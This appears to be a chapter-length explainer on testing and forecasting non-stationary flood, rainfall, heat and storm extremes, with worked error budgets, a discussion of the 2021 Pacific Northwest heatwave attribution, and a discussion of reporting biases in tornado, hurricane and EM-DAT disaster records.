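The rate may still change outside the range of past temperatures. Most gauge records span less than one degree of global warming, while engineers may have to plan for two or three. The physics of vapour holds over that range, but storms, soils and snow may respond differently, as hourly rain in Hong Kong does once the dew point passes 23 °C.

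## Tests of time-varying models on later data

A non-stationary model always fits past floods at least as well as the stationary model it extends, but it may not forecast later floods any better. To find out, researchers can fit both models to the early part of a record and compare their forecasts with the rest, or check both models against a later extreme event that was not used in the fit.

### Three forecasts for American rivers

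Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, split each of 1,250 US records of annual peak flow in half. They fitted a log-Pearson Type III distribution, a three-parameter distribution standard in US flood studies, to the first half of each record twice, once with constant parameters and once with a trend in the parameters. They then made three forecasts for the second half. The stationary forecast kept the constant parameters, and the non-stationary forecast continued the trend through those years. The "updated stationary" forecast used the trend to estimate the parameters at the end of the first half, then held them at those values.

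The stationary forecasts did best overall, and continuing the trend was rarely the best choice. But the updated stationary forecast was much better than both of the others for rivers where physical changes in the watershed, such as those caused by human activity, had affected the flows in the first half. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk on such rivers. The fitted trend was useful for estimating how far the river had already changed, but not for predicting further change.

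A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the fitting and test periods each last 2T years, the location parameter rises by b a year throughout, and the fitted slope has standard error s. All three forecasts share some error from uncertainty about the average level. The table gives the remaining error in each forecast, with typical values in m³/s for a 30-year fit to the drifting river from the earlier sections and to the same river without drift.

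| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error, rising 1 a year | Typical error, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 4.33b²T² | 31 | 0 |
| Trend continued | 4.33s²T² | 30 | 30 |
| Updated stationary | (1.33b² + s²)T² | 22 | 14 |

A forecast that continues the trend beats the stationary forecast only if the true slope is larger than its standard error. The updated forecast is the best of the three when the slope is between about 0.6 and 1.6 standard errors, and the stationary forecast is the best when the slope is smaller than that.

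The calculation assumes that the trend continues, but many human changes to a river happen only once. Suppose a new dam lowers the location by 40 m³/s halfway through the fitting period. In the test period the stationary forecast is 20 m³/s too high, because it averages the years before and after the dam. A straight line fitted to the same years is 10 too low at the end of the fitting period, so the updated forecast is 10 too low throughout the test period. A forecast that extends the line is 40 too low by the middle of the test period and 70 by the end.

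Vogel and Kroll (2020) studied an even simpler way of updating, averaging only the most recent part of the record. They derived the fraction of the record that minimises the expected squared error. This recent average is generally a better estimate of the mean than a fitted trend line if the trend's p-value is above about 0.05, as it usually is in a short record.

### Rainfall forecasts thirty years ahead

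A single split gives only one test per record, and the result may depend on where the split falls. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis (2020), in *Projecting the future of rainfall extremes*, therefore moved the split forward year by year through 60 daily rainfall records, each more than 150 years long. At each step they forecast the next 30 years with a mean and with a straight-line trend, fitting each first to the latest 30 years and then to the whole record up to that point. They scored each forecast by its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the yearly values.

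| Forecast | Error in annual maximum (mm) | Error in annual total (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of latest 30 years | 16.0 | 149 |
| Mean of all earlier years | 16.1 | 154 |
| Trend over all earlier years | 16.7 | 155 |
| Trend over latest 30 years | 18.8 | 175 |

The recent trend did worst on both measures. For annual maxima, its error was 17 per cent larger than that of the recent mean. Extrapolating a line fitted to 30 independent years with no trend would make the error about 19 per cent larger, so the trends forecast about as badly as if they had been fitted to noise.

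However, warming could still affect heavy rain. At the physical rate of about 7 per cent per degree, half a degree of warming would raise an annual maximum of 50 mm by less than 2 mm. Ignoring this rise would increase the error only from 16.0 to about 16.1 mm, because almost all the error comes from ordinary variation between years. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis also compared four separate forecast periods and found that trends did no better in 1980–2009 than in earlier ones. This is evidence against the idea that recent trends are more reliable, but the comparison is too coarse to detect a change of 2 mm.

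These were tests of calendar trends. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis also considered natural climate oscillations as covariates, but found little reason for optimism because the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European rainfall, is hard to predict more than a season ahead. They cite a study in which forecasts of streamflow extremes over decades, based on this oscillation, were so uncertain as to be almost uninformative. Global temperature is easier to project, although uncertainty about its future path still widens the confidence intervals.

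There is also evidence against relying on old probabilities. Diffenbaugh (2020), in *Verification of extreme event attribution*, estimated the probabilities of unprecedented events from one period and compared them with how often such events occurred in a later one. The earlier estimates were too low, especially for hot and wet events. Most of the gap was explained by increases in climate forcing between the two periods, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases. This is compatible with the poor record of fitted trends, because a local trend can be too noisy to extrapolate even when the average probability across many places has clearly risen.

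### How World Weather Attribution uses global temperature

World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists that rapidly studies how climate change affected particular weather disasters, uses global temperature as its covariate. For heatwaves, it typically fits a GEV distribution to the hottest day of each year and, as Westra and colleagues did for rainfall, lets only the location parameter vary, as μ₀ + α × T. Here T is global temperature averaged over four years to reduce the influence of El Niño, and α is how many degrees local extremes shift per degree of global warming. The group then calculates the probability of the event at today's global temperature, p₁, and at that of the late nineteenth century, p₀. The ratio p₁/p₀ is the group's estimate of how many times more likely warming has made the event. The group repeats the comparison in climate models that reproduce the region's climate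 well enough, and combines the results.

The statistical part of this method assumes that α measures the effect of human-caused warming. Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023), in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, tested this assumption on a simulation of the preindustrial climate with constant greenhouse gases. They still found α well above zero for Australian heat extremes. El Niño raises global temperature slightly and can affect Australian heat strongly, so the fitted model attributes a large local change to a small global one.

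The problem should shrink as the world warms, because greenhouse gases cause a growing share of the variation in global temperature. Suppose local extremes rise by 5 degrees per degree of natural global variation but by only 1 degree per degree of forced warming. With only natural variation, the fitted α would be 5. If the record also contains forced warming, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C against 0.08 °C for the natural part, and the two are uncorrelated, α falls to about 1.3. The preindustrial test shows that a positive α is not enough to establish a human cause, but it exaggerates the likely error in a record that contains 1 °C of warming. Sherman and colleagues also note that World Weather Attribution requires evidence from climate models before it attributes an event.

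### A heatwave above the model's upper limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia alone. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) applied the World Weather Attribution method to an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They averaged daily maximum temperatures over the area and took the highest value of each year. The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

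The model was first fitted to the years up to 2020. It described those years very well, with extremes warming about twice as fast as the globe. But the shape parameter was about −0.4, and a negative shape parameter means the distribution has a maximum. In the climate of 2021 this maximum was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The observed temperature was higher, so the model gave it a probability of zero, even though it allowed for global warming.

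A small change in the shape moves the limit a long way. If the scale is 1.6 °C, a shape of −0.4 puts the maximum 4 °C above the location parameter, and a shape of −0.2 puts it 8 °C above. Philip and colleagues tried two ways of using the fact that the heatwave had happened. (The return periods below are for the 2021 climate.)

| Treatment of 2021 | Shape parameter | Return period of 39.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
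| Left out of the fit | about −0.4 | infinite |
| Left out, but fits that make it impossible rejected | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| Included in the fit | −0.5 to 0.0 | about 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

Philip and colleagues found none of these fully satisfactory but adopted the third. After combining it with climate models, they estimated that warming had made the heatwave about 2 °C hotter and at least 150 times more likely. They concluded that such heat would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming, and argued that this general conclusion did not depend strongly on the exact return period.

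Including the event creates a selection problem, because nobody would have run the analysis if the summer had been ordinary. Philip and colleagues estimated that about 60 separate heatwaves of this size could fit on the world's land, so a 1,000-year heatwave should occur somewhere about every 15 years. Their series begins in 1950 and covers 72 years. If the 60 regions were independent, the chance of at least one 1,000-year heatwave in that period would be 7 per cent in a given region and about 99 per cent across all of them. An analyst who studies only the region where it happened will tend to overestimate how common such heat is there.

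The heatwave may have been bad luck, or it may have belonged to a different statistical population from earlier ones. Philip and colleagues could not rule out that feedbacks, such as dry soil amplifying the heat, had made it worse than a model with a simple shift in the location parameter allows. Forecasters predicted the temperatures well several days ahead, so known physics could account for the weather that caused it.

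### What later studies made of the heatwave

Some later work supports the idea that the short record was at fault. Zeder (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, tested the standard method on large sets of climate simulations and on artificial data with a known distribution. Fits to short records generally underestimated high return levels, which made rare heatwaves look rarer than they were. This bias has grown in recent decades as the warming signal has strengthened. An upper limit that is too low is therefore a predictable failure of the method and can occur without any unusual feedback.

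*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues in which adding the 2021 temperatures made the GEV distribution fit noticeably worse at many weather stations. It also cites McKinnon and Simpson, who searched a large set of climate simulations for places with similarly shaped temperature distributions and found that comparable extremes occurred only about once in 100,000 years.

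Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better statistical model could have shown in advance that the temperatures of the 2021 heatwave were possible. They fitted four models to summer maximum temperatures at 438 US stations from 1950 to 2020, then counted the stations where the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated upper limit.

| Model | Stations above the limit |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, greenhouse forcing only | 38% |
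| Each station alone, with drought, El Niño and urbanisation added | 28% |
| Same covariates, parameters vary smoothly across the region | 10.3% |
| Same, and stations can be extreme in the same year | 3.4% |

Adding covariates helped, but sharing information between stations helped more. A station with 70 years of data has recorded few extreme heatwaves, and neighbouring stations may have recorded some that it did not. Leaving the urbanisation covariate out of the final model would still have raised the share from 3.4 to 9.4 per cent.

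The improvement is real, but this was not quite a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues chose their model after the heatwave. The drought index they used for 2021 also covers June to August and is partly calculated from temperature, so it contains some of the heat it is supposed to explain. Another problem is that models with higher upper limits score better. A model with a positive shape parameter has no upper limit, so it would pass at every station, however badly it estimated the probabilities. Planners need to know how likely a heatwave is, as well as whether it is possible, because they would prepare differently for a 1,000-year event and a 100,000-year event.

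### How much a test period can reveal about rare events

Hold-out tests work best for events that happen several times in the test period. Suppose an analyst tests a model on 50 independent years, and the true chance of exceeding some level in a given year is twice what the model gives. The analyst rejects the model if too many years exceed the level, with the cutoff set to keep the chance of rejecting a correct model below 10 per cent.

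| Level according to the model | Expected exceedances | Reject the model at | False alarms | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 5 | 9 or more | 6% | 69% |
| 100-year | 0.5 | 2 or more | 9% | 26% |
| 1,000-year | 0.05 | 1 or more | 5% | 10% |

Fifty years can therefore give a fair test of a 10-year flood, but a model that gets the 1,000-year flood wrong by a factor of two will pass nine times out of ten. Scores based on every year, like the one used for the rainfall forecasts, are even less useful for testing the tail. Two models with the same mean get the same root mean squared error even if one predicts a far larger 1,000-year storm.

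A single observation above a model's upper limit refutes the model, but 50 years without one hardly support it. Refuting a model also doesn't identify the correct tail. The 2021 heatwave ruled out a limit of 35.5 °C, but return periods from 100 years to well over 10,000 remained possible, depending on how the analyst treated the event.

Pooling many places gives a test more rare events. If each of 1,250 rivers had 40 test years, there would be 50,000 river-years and about 500 floods above a correctly estimated 100-year level. Some rivers flood in the same storm, so these floods would provide less information than 500 independent ones, but researchers could still use the count to check whether a method underestimates 100-year floods on average. They would need other evidence to judge the estimate for any one river, because overestimates on some rivers can cancel underestimates on others.

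Splitting records also shortens the fitting periods, which distorts the tail estimates being tested. Patel (2025) measured this effect in 13,000 years of simulated climate on an idealised planet covered by water. Fits to records shorter than 30 years generally underestimated the shape parameter, which made return levels for extreme rain and temperature substantially too low. Removing the bias took 30 to 50 years of data, depending on the variable and latitude. Each half of a 60-year record is at the bottom of that range. Combining many short segments did not solve the problem, even when they added up to a large amount of data, because their errors tended to be in the same direction.

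## Uncertainty budgets for forecasts that depend on a projected covariate

Researchers testing a model on past data already know the covariate's values, but an engineer designing for 2080 has to forecast them. Error enters at each step as the engineer estimates how much the world will warm under an emissions path, converts that warming into a local change in rainfall, and uses the change to adjust a distribution whose tail was estimated from a short record.

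Suppose the engineer raises a design rainfall by a fixed percentage per degree of warming. At 4 per cent per degree and 1.5 degrees of warming, the multiplier is 1.04^1.5, or 1.06. At 10 per cent per degree and 4 degrees, it is 1.1^4, or 1.46. Both rates are within the range that Wasko and colleagues consider likely for daily rain.

The original estimate also has a sampling error. The example gauge from the section on temperature has a 100-year daily rainfall of 138 mm. With 50 years of data, its standard error is about 24 mm, or 17 per cent. If the engineer knew the shape parameter exactly, the standard error would be 8 per cent.

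### Combining the errors by simulation

The usual way to combine these errors is to simulate the whole chain many times:

1. Choose an emissions path, and draw an amount of global warming from the climate projections for that path.
2. Draw a rate of change in rainfall per degree.
3. Draw a location, scale and shape together from the fitted model.
4. Calculate the return level, and repeat thousands of times.

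*Non-stationarity in Esbjerg sea-level return levels* (Thejll, Guttorp and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar method to a Danish port. It fits a GEV distribution whose location parameter depends on mean sea level, then simulates future annual maxima from climate-model projections of mean sea level. The median estimate of the 100-year level in 2100 is 6.5 metres above today's mean sea level.

For the rain gauge, we assume independent 90 per cent ranges of 4 to 10 per cent for the increase per degree and 1.5 to 4 degrees for warming above the record's average temperature. The multiplier then has a median of about 1.20 and a 90 per cent range of 1.08 to 1.37. Combining the two low ends and the two high ends would give a wider range, 1.06 to 1.46, but both inputs are rarely extreme at once. Including the sampling error gives a 100-year level of 166 mm, with a range of 122 to 224. The table shows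 how much each source contributes to the variance, calculated on a logarithmic scale because the errors multiply.

| Source of error | 50-year record | Pooled data worth 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter | 65% | 28% |
| Location and scale | 21% | 9% |
| Amount of warming | 8% | 33% |
| Rate per degree | 6% | 28% |

The missing 2 per cent in the last column comes from the interaction between warming and rate. At a single gauge, the climate forecast contributes much less uncertainty than the tail. It becomes the main source of uncertainty only when the engineer can pool data from many gauges.

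The budget also depends on a judgement about emissions. Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022) point out in *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* that the commonly used scenarios have no probabilities attached. Anyone who calls 1.5 to 4 degrees a 90 per cent range is therefore making an assumption about how likely strong climate policy is. An engineer can avoid that assumption by running the simulation separately for each scenario and reporting a range for each.

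### When the errors are not independent

If the climate models that warmed most also had the highest rainfall rates, the multiplier would span its full range of 1.06 to 1.46. If the highest rates instead always went with the least warming, the errors would nearly cancel, and the range would shrink to about 1.15 to 1.20. The two inputs have the same ranges in both cases, so the multiplier's range also depends on how the inputs are correlated.

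Parameters fitted to the same data usually have correlated errors. A straight line fitted to 30 years of peaks from the drifting river has two parameters, its level in the first year and its slope. If the estimated starting level is too high by chance, the estimated slope is usually too low. The line's level in year 30 has a standard error of 16 m³/s, but drawing the two parameters independently would give 32 m³/s. Step 3 therefore draws them together.

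Even independent errors can interact, because the effect of one may depend on the size of another. An analyst who varies one parameter at a time would miss these interactions. In the GEV formula, the scale multiplies a function of the shape, so an error in the shape has a larger effect at a gauge with a large scale. *Neglecting Uncertainties Biases House-Elevation Decisions to Manage Riverine Flood Risks* (2020) broke down the variance in projected flood damage to houses and found that the largest interactions were between the parameters of the flood-frequency model.

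### Which source dominates at which horizon

Blanusa and colleagues calculated the total uncertainty in climate projections as the sum of three parts. Internal variability is the variance among runs of one climate model that differ only in their starting conditions, averaged over models. Model uncertainty is the variance between the models' average results, and scenario uncertainty is the variance between the averages for different emissions scenarios.

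They applied this to the number of days per year, averaged over ten years, that exceed a level expected about once a decade in 1995–2014. The largest sources were:

| Period | Extreme heat | Extreme rain |
|---|---|---|
| Next two decades | Internal variability | Internal variability |
| Mid-century | Models and scenarios in the tropics, internal variability elsewhere | Internal variability, except in some tropical regions |
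| End of century | Models and scenarios, about 40% each | Internal variability, except in some tropical regions |

Better climate models would therefore narrow the total range less than one might hope, since removing a source that makes up 40 per cent of the variance narrows it by only 23 per cent (1 − √0.6). The model share also depends on which models are included. Blanusa and colleagues left out CanESM5 because it warms implausibly fast, and including it would have raised the model share significantly.

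Internal variability is so large here partly because the measured quantity includes chance variation in the number of exceedances. If a level has an expected one exceedance per decade and exceedances are independent, 37 per cent of decades have none and 26 per cent have two or more, even when the forecast probability is exactly right. An engineer who designs for a stated annual exceedance probability has already allowed for this variation, so adding it as uncertainty about the probability would count it twice.

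Differences between models contributed more of the uncertainty in a study of the size of extreme rain, rather than the number of extreme days. *The difference in the uncertainty sources between future projections* (Juzbašić, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15 combinations of global and regional models for East Asia. For rainfall on the wettest day of the summer, internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty in the 2030s, but differences between models were the largest on average over the century. The emissions scenario had become an important source by the end of the century.

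The method may also explain part of the disagreement. Juzbašić and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each projection and assumed that the scatter around it stays constant, whereas Blanusa and colleagues found that internal variability in the number of extreme days grows as such days become more common. Juzbašić and colleagues also assumed that the three sources of uncertainty are independent, although their models' projections generally differed more under high emissions than under low ones. An average over scenarios therefore understates the uncertainty in the high-emissions projection. Drawing the warming and the rate from the same model and scenario avoids this.

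Projecting river floods requires further modelling steps. *Regional Flood Risk Projections under Climate Change* (Sharma, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) used output from 13 climate models to drive a runoff model for rivers across Pennsylvania, fitted a GPD with time-varying parameters to the resulting flows, and mapped the 100-year flood with a hydraulic model. Climate was the largest source of uncertainty, but runoff and hydraulics together accounted for as much as 37 per cent of the total. All 13 projections used the same high-emissions pathway, so this budget does not include scenario uncertainty.

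The projected rate per degree is also uncertain. *Projections and uncertainty decomposition in CMIP6 models for extreme precipitation scaling rates* (Sothearith and Ahn, 2025) found that the choice of climate model was the main source of that uncertainty and recommended using at least nine models.

### Choosing a covariate and a formula

None of these budgets includes the possibility that the statistical model has the wrong covariate. *An Integration and Assessment of Covariates of Nonstationary Storm Surge Statistical Behavior* (2018) estimated the 100-year storm surge at Norfolk, Virginia, in 2065 using four covariates in turn: time, global temperature, global sea level and the North Atlantic Oscillation. For each covariate, it averaged a stationary model and three non-stationary ones, weighting each by how well the data supported it. The median estimate rose by between 4 and 23 centimetres,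 depending on the covariate.

Temperature and sea level widened the range compared with the stationary model, while time and the oscillation narrowed it. The range for time leaves out the possibility that the past rate of change won't continue, so its narrowness is no reason to prefer time as the covariate. *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020) fitted 13 models with the same four kinds of covariate at each tide gauge, and its estimates of the 50-year level also varied widely at gauges with at least 55 years of data.

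The analyst must also decide which parameters change, and how. Leach, Ewans and Jonathan (2026), in *Model selection in extreme value regression for estimation of changes in return values over time*, compared rules for making this choice for climate-model output from desert regions and the UK. They considered 11 GEV models, from one with constant parameters to one in which location, scale and shape all follow quadratic curves. They simulated 100 datasets from each model and checked which rule estimated the change in the 100-year temperature over a century with the smallest error.

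The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) did best. It scores each model by its misfit plus a penalty for each parameter, equal to the logarithm of the number of observations. Each dataset covered 86 years in each of three scenarios, so the penalty was about 5.6 per parameter, compared with 2 for the Akaike criterion. When the true location parameter followed a quadratic curve and the other parameters were constant, BIC chose a straight line in 90 of the 100 datasets, but its errors were still fairly small. In the one case tested, averaging all 11 models gave a typical error of 4.0 °C, compared with 3.1 °C for BIC.

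On the real climate-model output, BIC usually selected a model in which only the location varied, and never one in which the shape varied. This is weak evidence that the shape is constant, because BIC also selected a constant shape in 93 of 100 simulated datasets where all three parameters varied linearly. The typical error in those simulations was 9.3 °C, compared with 4.4 °C when the shape was constant, so a simple model can be badly wrong about the tail even when it is the best available choice.

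The choice of emissions scenario also had a large effect. Leach and colleagues estimated that the 100-year maximum temperature in the Sahara would change by −0.4, 2.9 or 10.2 °C between 2025 and 2125 under low, intermediate and high emissions. These estimates rely on extending the fitted curves 25 years past the end of the climate-model output.

### "Stationarity is undead"

Serinaldi and Kilsby argued in *Stationarity is undead* (2015) that this extra uncertainty can cancel the benefit of a non-stationary model. They reanalyzed three published examples: Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, North Carolina, the Red River of the North in North Dakota and Minnesota, and Assunpink Creek in Trenton, New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the point estimates and examined how much the results depended on the choice of model.

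Serinaldi and Kilsby concluded that a river's own flood record isn't enough to justify a non-stationary model. Such a model assumes that its formula will hold throughout the design life, so the analyst needs to identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change. When the formula comes only from fitting curves to data, the choice of curve adds uncertainty, and the model may not make estimates of extreme floods more accurate or credible. A wrong choice can also produce physically inconsistent results. Where the form of the model is uncertain, they recommend keeping a stationary model for design, with an uncertainty range that allows for persistence.

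*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Design Floods under Nonstationary Conditions* developed three ways to calculate such intervals for non-stationary GEV models and tried them on Assunpink Creek. The delta method estimates the error in the return level from the errors in the parameters and how steeply the level changes with each one (the 17 per cent for the rain gauge also came from this method). The bootstrap simulates many records, refits the model to each and measures the spread of the resulting return levels. The profile likelihood interval contains every return level that is reasonably compatible with the data.

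*Uncertainty of stationary and nonstationary models for rainfall frequency analysis* (Ouarda, Charron and St-Hilaire, 2019) used the bootstrap to compare stationary and non-stationary intervals at three airports in the United Arab Emirates with 30 to 37 years of records. The covariates were two Pacific climate indices, averaged over the summer before the winter rains, so a forecaster would already know their values.

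At Ras Al Khaimah, the two models' intervals for the median annual maximum did not overlap in years when one index was strongly negative, which usually means heavy rain. For rarer rainfall, the intervals widened until each contained the other model's estimate. Using two covariates made them much wider. In Abu Dhabi, both indices pointed to a dry 2012, yet the two-covariate model predicted heavier rainfall than the stationary model at annual exceedance probabilities below about 5 per cent. The two-covariate model fitted the past better than simpler models but had too many parameters for such short records.

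A non-stationary model can be worth using even where its interval overlaps heavily with the stationary one, if both estimates share the same sampling error. Ouarda and colleagues conclude that such overlap rules the model out, which is too strict in this case. At the example rain gauge, the stationary 90 per cent range of 104 to 182 mm overlaps widely with the range with warming, 122 to 224 mm. But the simulation multiplies the same uncertain starting level by the climate factor, which raises it by at least 8 per cent in 95 per cent of draws, so the engineer may be unsure of the level and still be confident that it will rise.

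### When a biased model is better, and when it is not

If the 100-year level is changing, pooling more data can make a stationary interval less likely to contain the future level. Suppose the gauge's 100-year level will rise by 20 per cent. A stationary 90 per cent interval calculated from 50 years of data would contain the future level only about 71 per cent of the time. An interval calculated from pooled data worth 500 years would contain it about 4 per cent of the time, because the interval narrows around the old level.

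A forecaster therefore has to weigh the bias from ignoring change against the variance from estimating it, and which is larger depends on where the estimated rate of change comes from. Suppose the world warmed by 0.9 degrees during the gauge's 50-year record, and a model lets location and scale grow by the same percentage per degree. If the true rate is 7 per cent, the rate fitted at the gauge alone has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The table gives the approximate total error in the future 100-year level, including sampling error, under the earlier assumptions about warming.

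| How the engineer treats warming | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 26% |
| Uses the middle of the 4–10% range | 19% |
| Uses a rate fitted at the gauge | 50% |

The stationary model is much more accurate than a model that uses the rate fitted at the gauge, which supports Serinaldi and Kilsby. It is less accurate than a model that uses a rate based on physics and many other gauges, as Milly and colleagues would expect. Fitting one rate to about seven independent gauges like this one would reduce its standard error to roughly the size of the rate itself. Using that rate would then be about as accurate as using the stationary model, which ignores warming.

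The stationary model also suits short projects. If a culvert needs replacing before the climate is 0.3 degrees warmer than the average of the record, ignoring that warming adds an error of about 2 per cent, far less than the sampling error of 17 per cent. In *Robust Adaptation To Multiscale Climate Variability*, Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2019) estimated risk from a limited record in simplified experiments with projects of different lengths. They found that whether short-term swings or long-term change mattered more depended on the length of the project. They favoured shorter design lives where analysts can identify and predict the swings between years and decades, because planners can then invest in stages. Doss-Gollin (2020) reached a related conclusion from a case study of raising a Dutch levee, in which a large but distant and uncertain rise in sea level did not necessarily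 justify building higher at once.

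## Disaster and storm records in which hazard, exposure and reporting all change

A river gauge records each year's highest flow whether or not the water harms anyone. A disaster database contains only events that caused harm and that somebody reported, so its yearly count is a product:

recorded events = hazard × exposure × reporting rate

Hazard is the yearly rate of damaging events per unit at risk, exposure is the number of units at risk, and the reporting rate is the share of events that enter the record. Suppose 1,000 towns stand on flood plains, each with a 5 per cent chance of a damaging flood in any year, and a database records 20 per cent of the floods. It gains an average of 10 entries a year. Fifty years later there are 4,000 such towns, each with the same chance of flooding, and the database records half of the floods. It now gains an average of 100 entries a year, a tenfold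 increase with no change in hazard.

A trend test would find a significant rise in this record, and the rise in entries is real. But the test cannot divide it among the three factors, and neither can a longer record, because any histories of hazard, exposure and reporting with the same product fit the counts equally well. The analyst needs information from outside the record. (AI incident records have the same problem.)

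People also tend to report large events more completely than small ones, which distorts the tail. Suppose 90 small and 10 large events happen every year, and people always report the large ones. If they report 10 per cent of the small ones, the record has 19 events, of which 53 per cent are large. If they later report 90 per cent of the small ones, it has 91 events, of which 11 per cent are large. Events seem to have become more frequent and milder, although only the reporting has changed. A GPD fitted above a threshold avoids this error if reporting above the threshold was complete throughout.

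### Tornadoes that nobody used to count

The number of tornadoes reported in the United States rose from about 600 a year in the 1950s to about 1,200 in the early 2000s. Verbout, Brooks and colleagues split the reports by the Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes from F0 to F5 by the damage they do, in *Evolution of the U.S. Tornado Database*. Tornadoes rated F1 or higher stayed near 500 a year from 1954 to 2003. Nearly all the growth therefore came from reports of F0 tornadoes, which rose from roughly 100 a year to 700.

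Weather radar, video cameras, networks of volunteer spotters and a more vigilant weather service made weak tornadoes easier to detect. Schaefer, Schneider and Kay found that tornado reports increased both gradually and in sudden jumps. They thought changes in American society were a more likely cause than changes in the weather.

Counting only stronger tornadoes doesn't always make the record consistent over time. Recorded tornadoes rated F2 or higher became less common, with a possible break in the late 1970s. The weather service adopted the scale only in the mid-1970s and rated earlier tornadoes from photographs and press accounts, apparently too high. Verbout and colleagues preferred to count tornadoes rated F1 or higher, because rating an F1 tornado as F2 doesn't change that total.

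They also needed to compare outbreaks across decades, so one of their definitions of a "big tornado day" was a day with more than a fixed percentage of the year's expected reports. They took the expected number from a straight line fitted to the annual totals. With the threshold at 1 per cent, a day needed more than 5.5 tornadoes to qualify in 1954 and more than 12.1 in 2003. This corrects for better reporting, but it would also remove a real increase in tornadoes.

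The flat count of tornadoes rated F1 and above is decent evidence that the doubling came from reporting. It is weaker evidence that the hazard was constant, since a falling hazard combined with better reporting could also keep the count flat. The ratings also depend on exposure, because a strong tornado in an empty field may damage nothing that an inspector can rate.

### Hurricanes that no ship met

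Before reconnaissance aircraft and weather satellites, people learned of a hurricane in the open Atlantic only if it passed near a ship or reached land. Vecchi and Knutson, in *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database*, estimated how many were missed between 1878 and 1965. They tested whether observers in each earlier year would have detected the hurricanes of the satellite era, given where ships were reporting that year. A hurricane counted as detected if its hurricane-force winds reached land, or if it came close to ships twice, at least once with hurricane-force winds.

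By this method, observers missed about three hurricanes a year at the start of the record and about half a hurricane a year just before satellites. The number missed rose briefly during both world wars. Adding the missing storms changed several results:

| Measure, 1878–2008 | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in hurricanes per year, per century | +1.42 (p = 0.02) | −1.01 (p = 0.18) |
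| Trend in share striking the US, per century | −15 points (p = 0.003) | −2 points (p = 0.56) |
| Correlation with Atlantic temperature | 0.62 to 0.66 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Correlation with Atlantic temperature relative to the tropics | 0.46 | 0.47 to 0.52 |

The second row is a useful check because hurricanes were recorded much more reliably along the populated US coast than over the open ocean. Hurricanes striking that coast show no significant trend. If early observers missed storms at sea, the share of recorded storms that struck land should fall over time, as it does in the raw data.

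Atlantic temperature looks like a good predictor of raw hurricane counts because it rose over the same period as the ability to detect hurricanes. After the correction, the difference between Atlantic and average tropical temperature is a better predictor. A covariate that rises along with the reporting rate can appear to explain an increase in recorded events that came from better reporting.

The correction also assumes stationarity, in that it treats earlier hurricanes as similar to satellite-era ones in track and size. Vecchi and Knutson further assumed that ships did not steer away from storms. Their estimate of missed hurricanes is too low if captains did avoid storms, and too high if forecasters at the time used ship reports that the modern archive lacks.

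Mongabay's *Historical records of Atlantic hurricanes are accurate says study* (2007) describes a rival estimate for tropical storms, made with a statistical model based on the climate factors that influence storm activity. By this estimate, the historical counts were only slightly too low and storms had become more numerous. But the model relies on the assumption that the link between climate and storms stayed the same, so the corrected counts cannot be used to test that link. Ship tracks are better for testing it because they measure observation separately from climate.

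Vecchi and Knutson concluded that the record does not support the claim that greenhouse warming strongly raises or lowers the number of Atlantic hurricanes. They corrected the number and duration of hurricanes, but not the intensity of the strongest ones.

### The fivefold rise in recorded disasters

EM-DAT, a database run by the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters in Belgium, covers disasters worldwide since 1900. An event qualifies if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* quotes a World Meteorological Organization report that disasters had increased fivefold, from 711 in 1970–1979 to 3,536 in 2000–2009. These figures correctly count the database's entries, but the centre began compiling disaster data only in 1973 and created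 EM-DAT in 1988. Its staff had warned as early as 2004 that the rise mainly reflected better recording of disasters.

Size again helps to identify the bias. Our World in Data split the events by number of deaths and found that the number of small ones rose greatly in the 1980s and 1990s, while large ones dominated the early decades. Recorded numbers of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions followed a similar pattern, although global warming has no significant effect on either. Comparing floods with earthquakes also allows for population growth, which exposes more people to both. The comparison is imperfect because seismographs may have made earthquakes easier to notice than floods in the early decades.

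EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* strongly recommends leaving data from before 2000 out of trend analyses. Since 2000 there has been no clear increase in the global count. With about 350 independent disasters a year, 25 years of data would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a steady rise of about 10 per cent over the period. In a country with five disasters a year, the rise would have to exceed 80 per cent to be detected as reliably. The global total is therefore enough to rule out a large worldwide increase since 2000, but not a large increase in one place or one type of disaster.

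Records since 2000 aren't uniform either. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues report in *EM-DAT* that staff stopped routinely checking several sources between 2009 and 2016, and began routinely checking a European Commission source in 2019. Seven countries account for about a third of the heatwaves recorded since 2000, and only about 20 per cent of all entries give a figure for economic damage.

Delforge and colleagues also suggest removing events with few deaths, because reporting of them has been less consistent. That works for counting deadly disasters, but not necessarily for measuring hazard. A cyclone that would have killed 500 people in 1960 may kill five after a country builds shelters and issues warnings, so the number of cyclones in the filtered record could fall even if cyclones themselves stay the same.

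### Restating old losses at today's wealth

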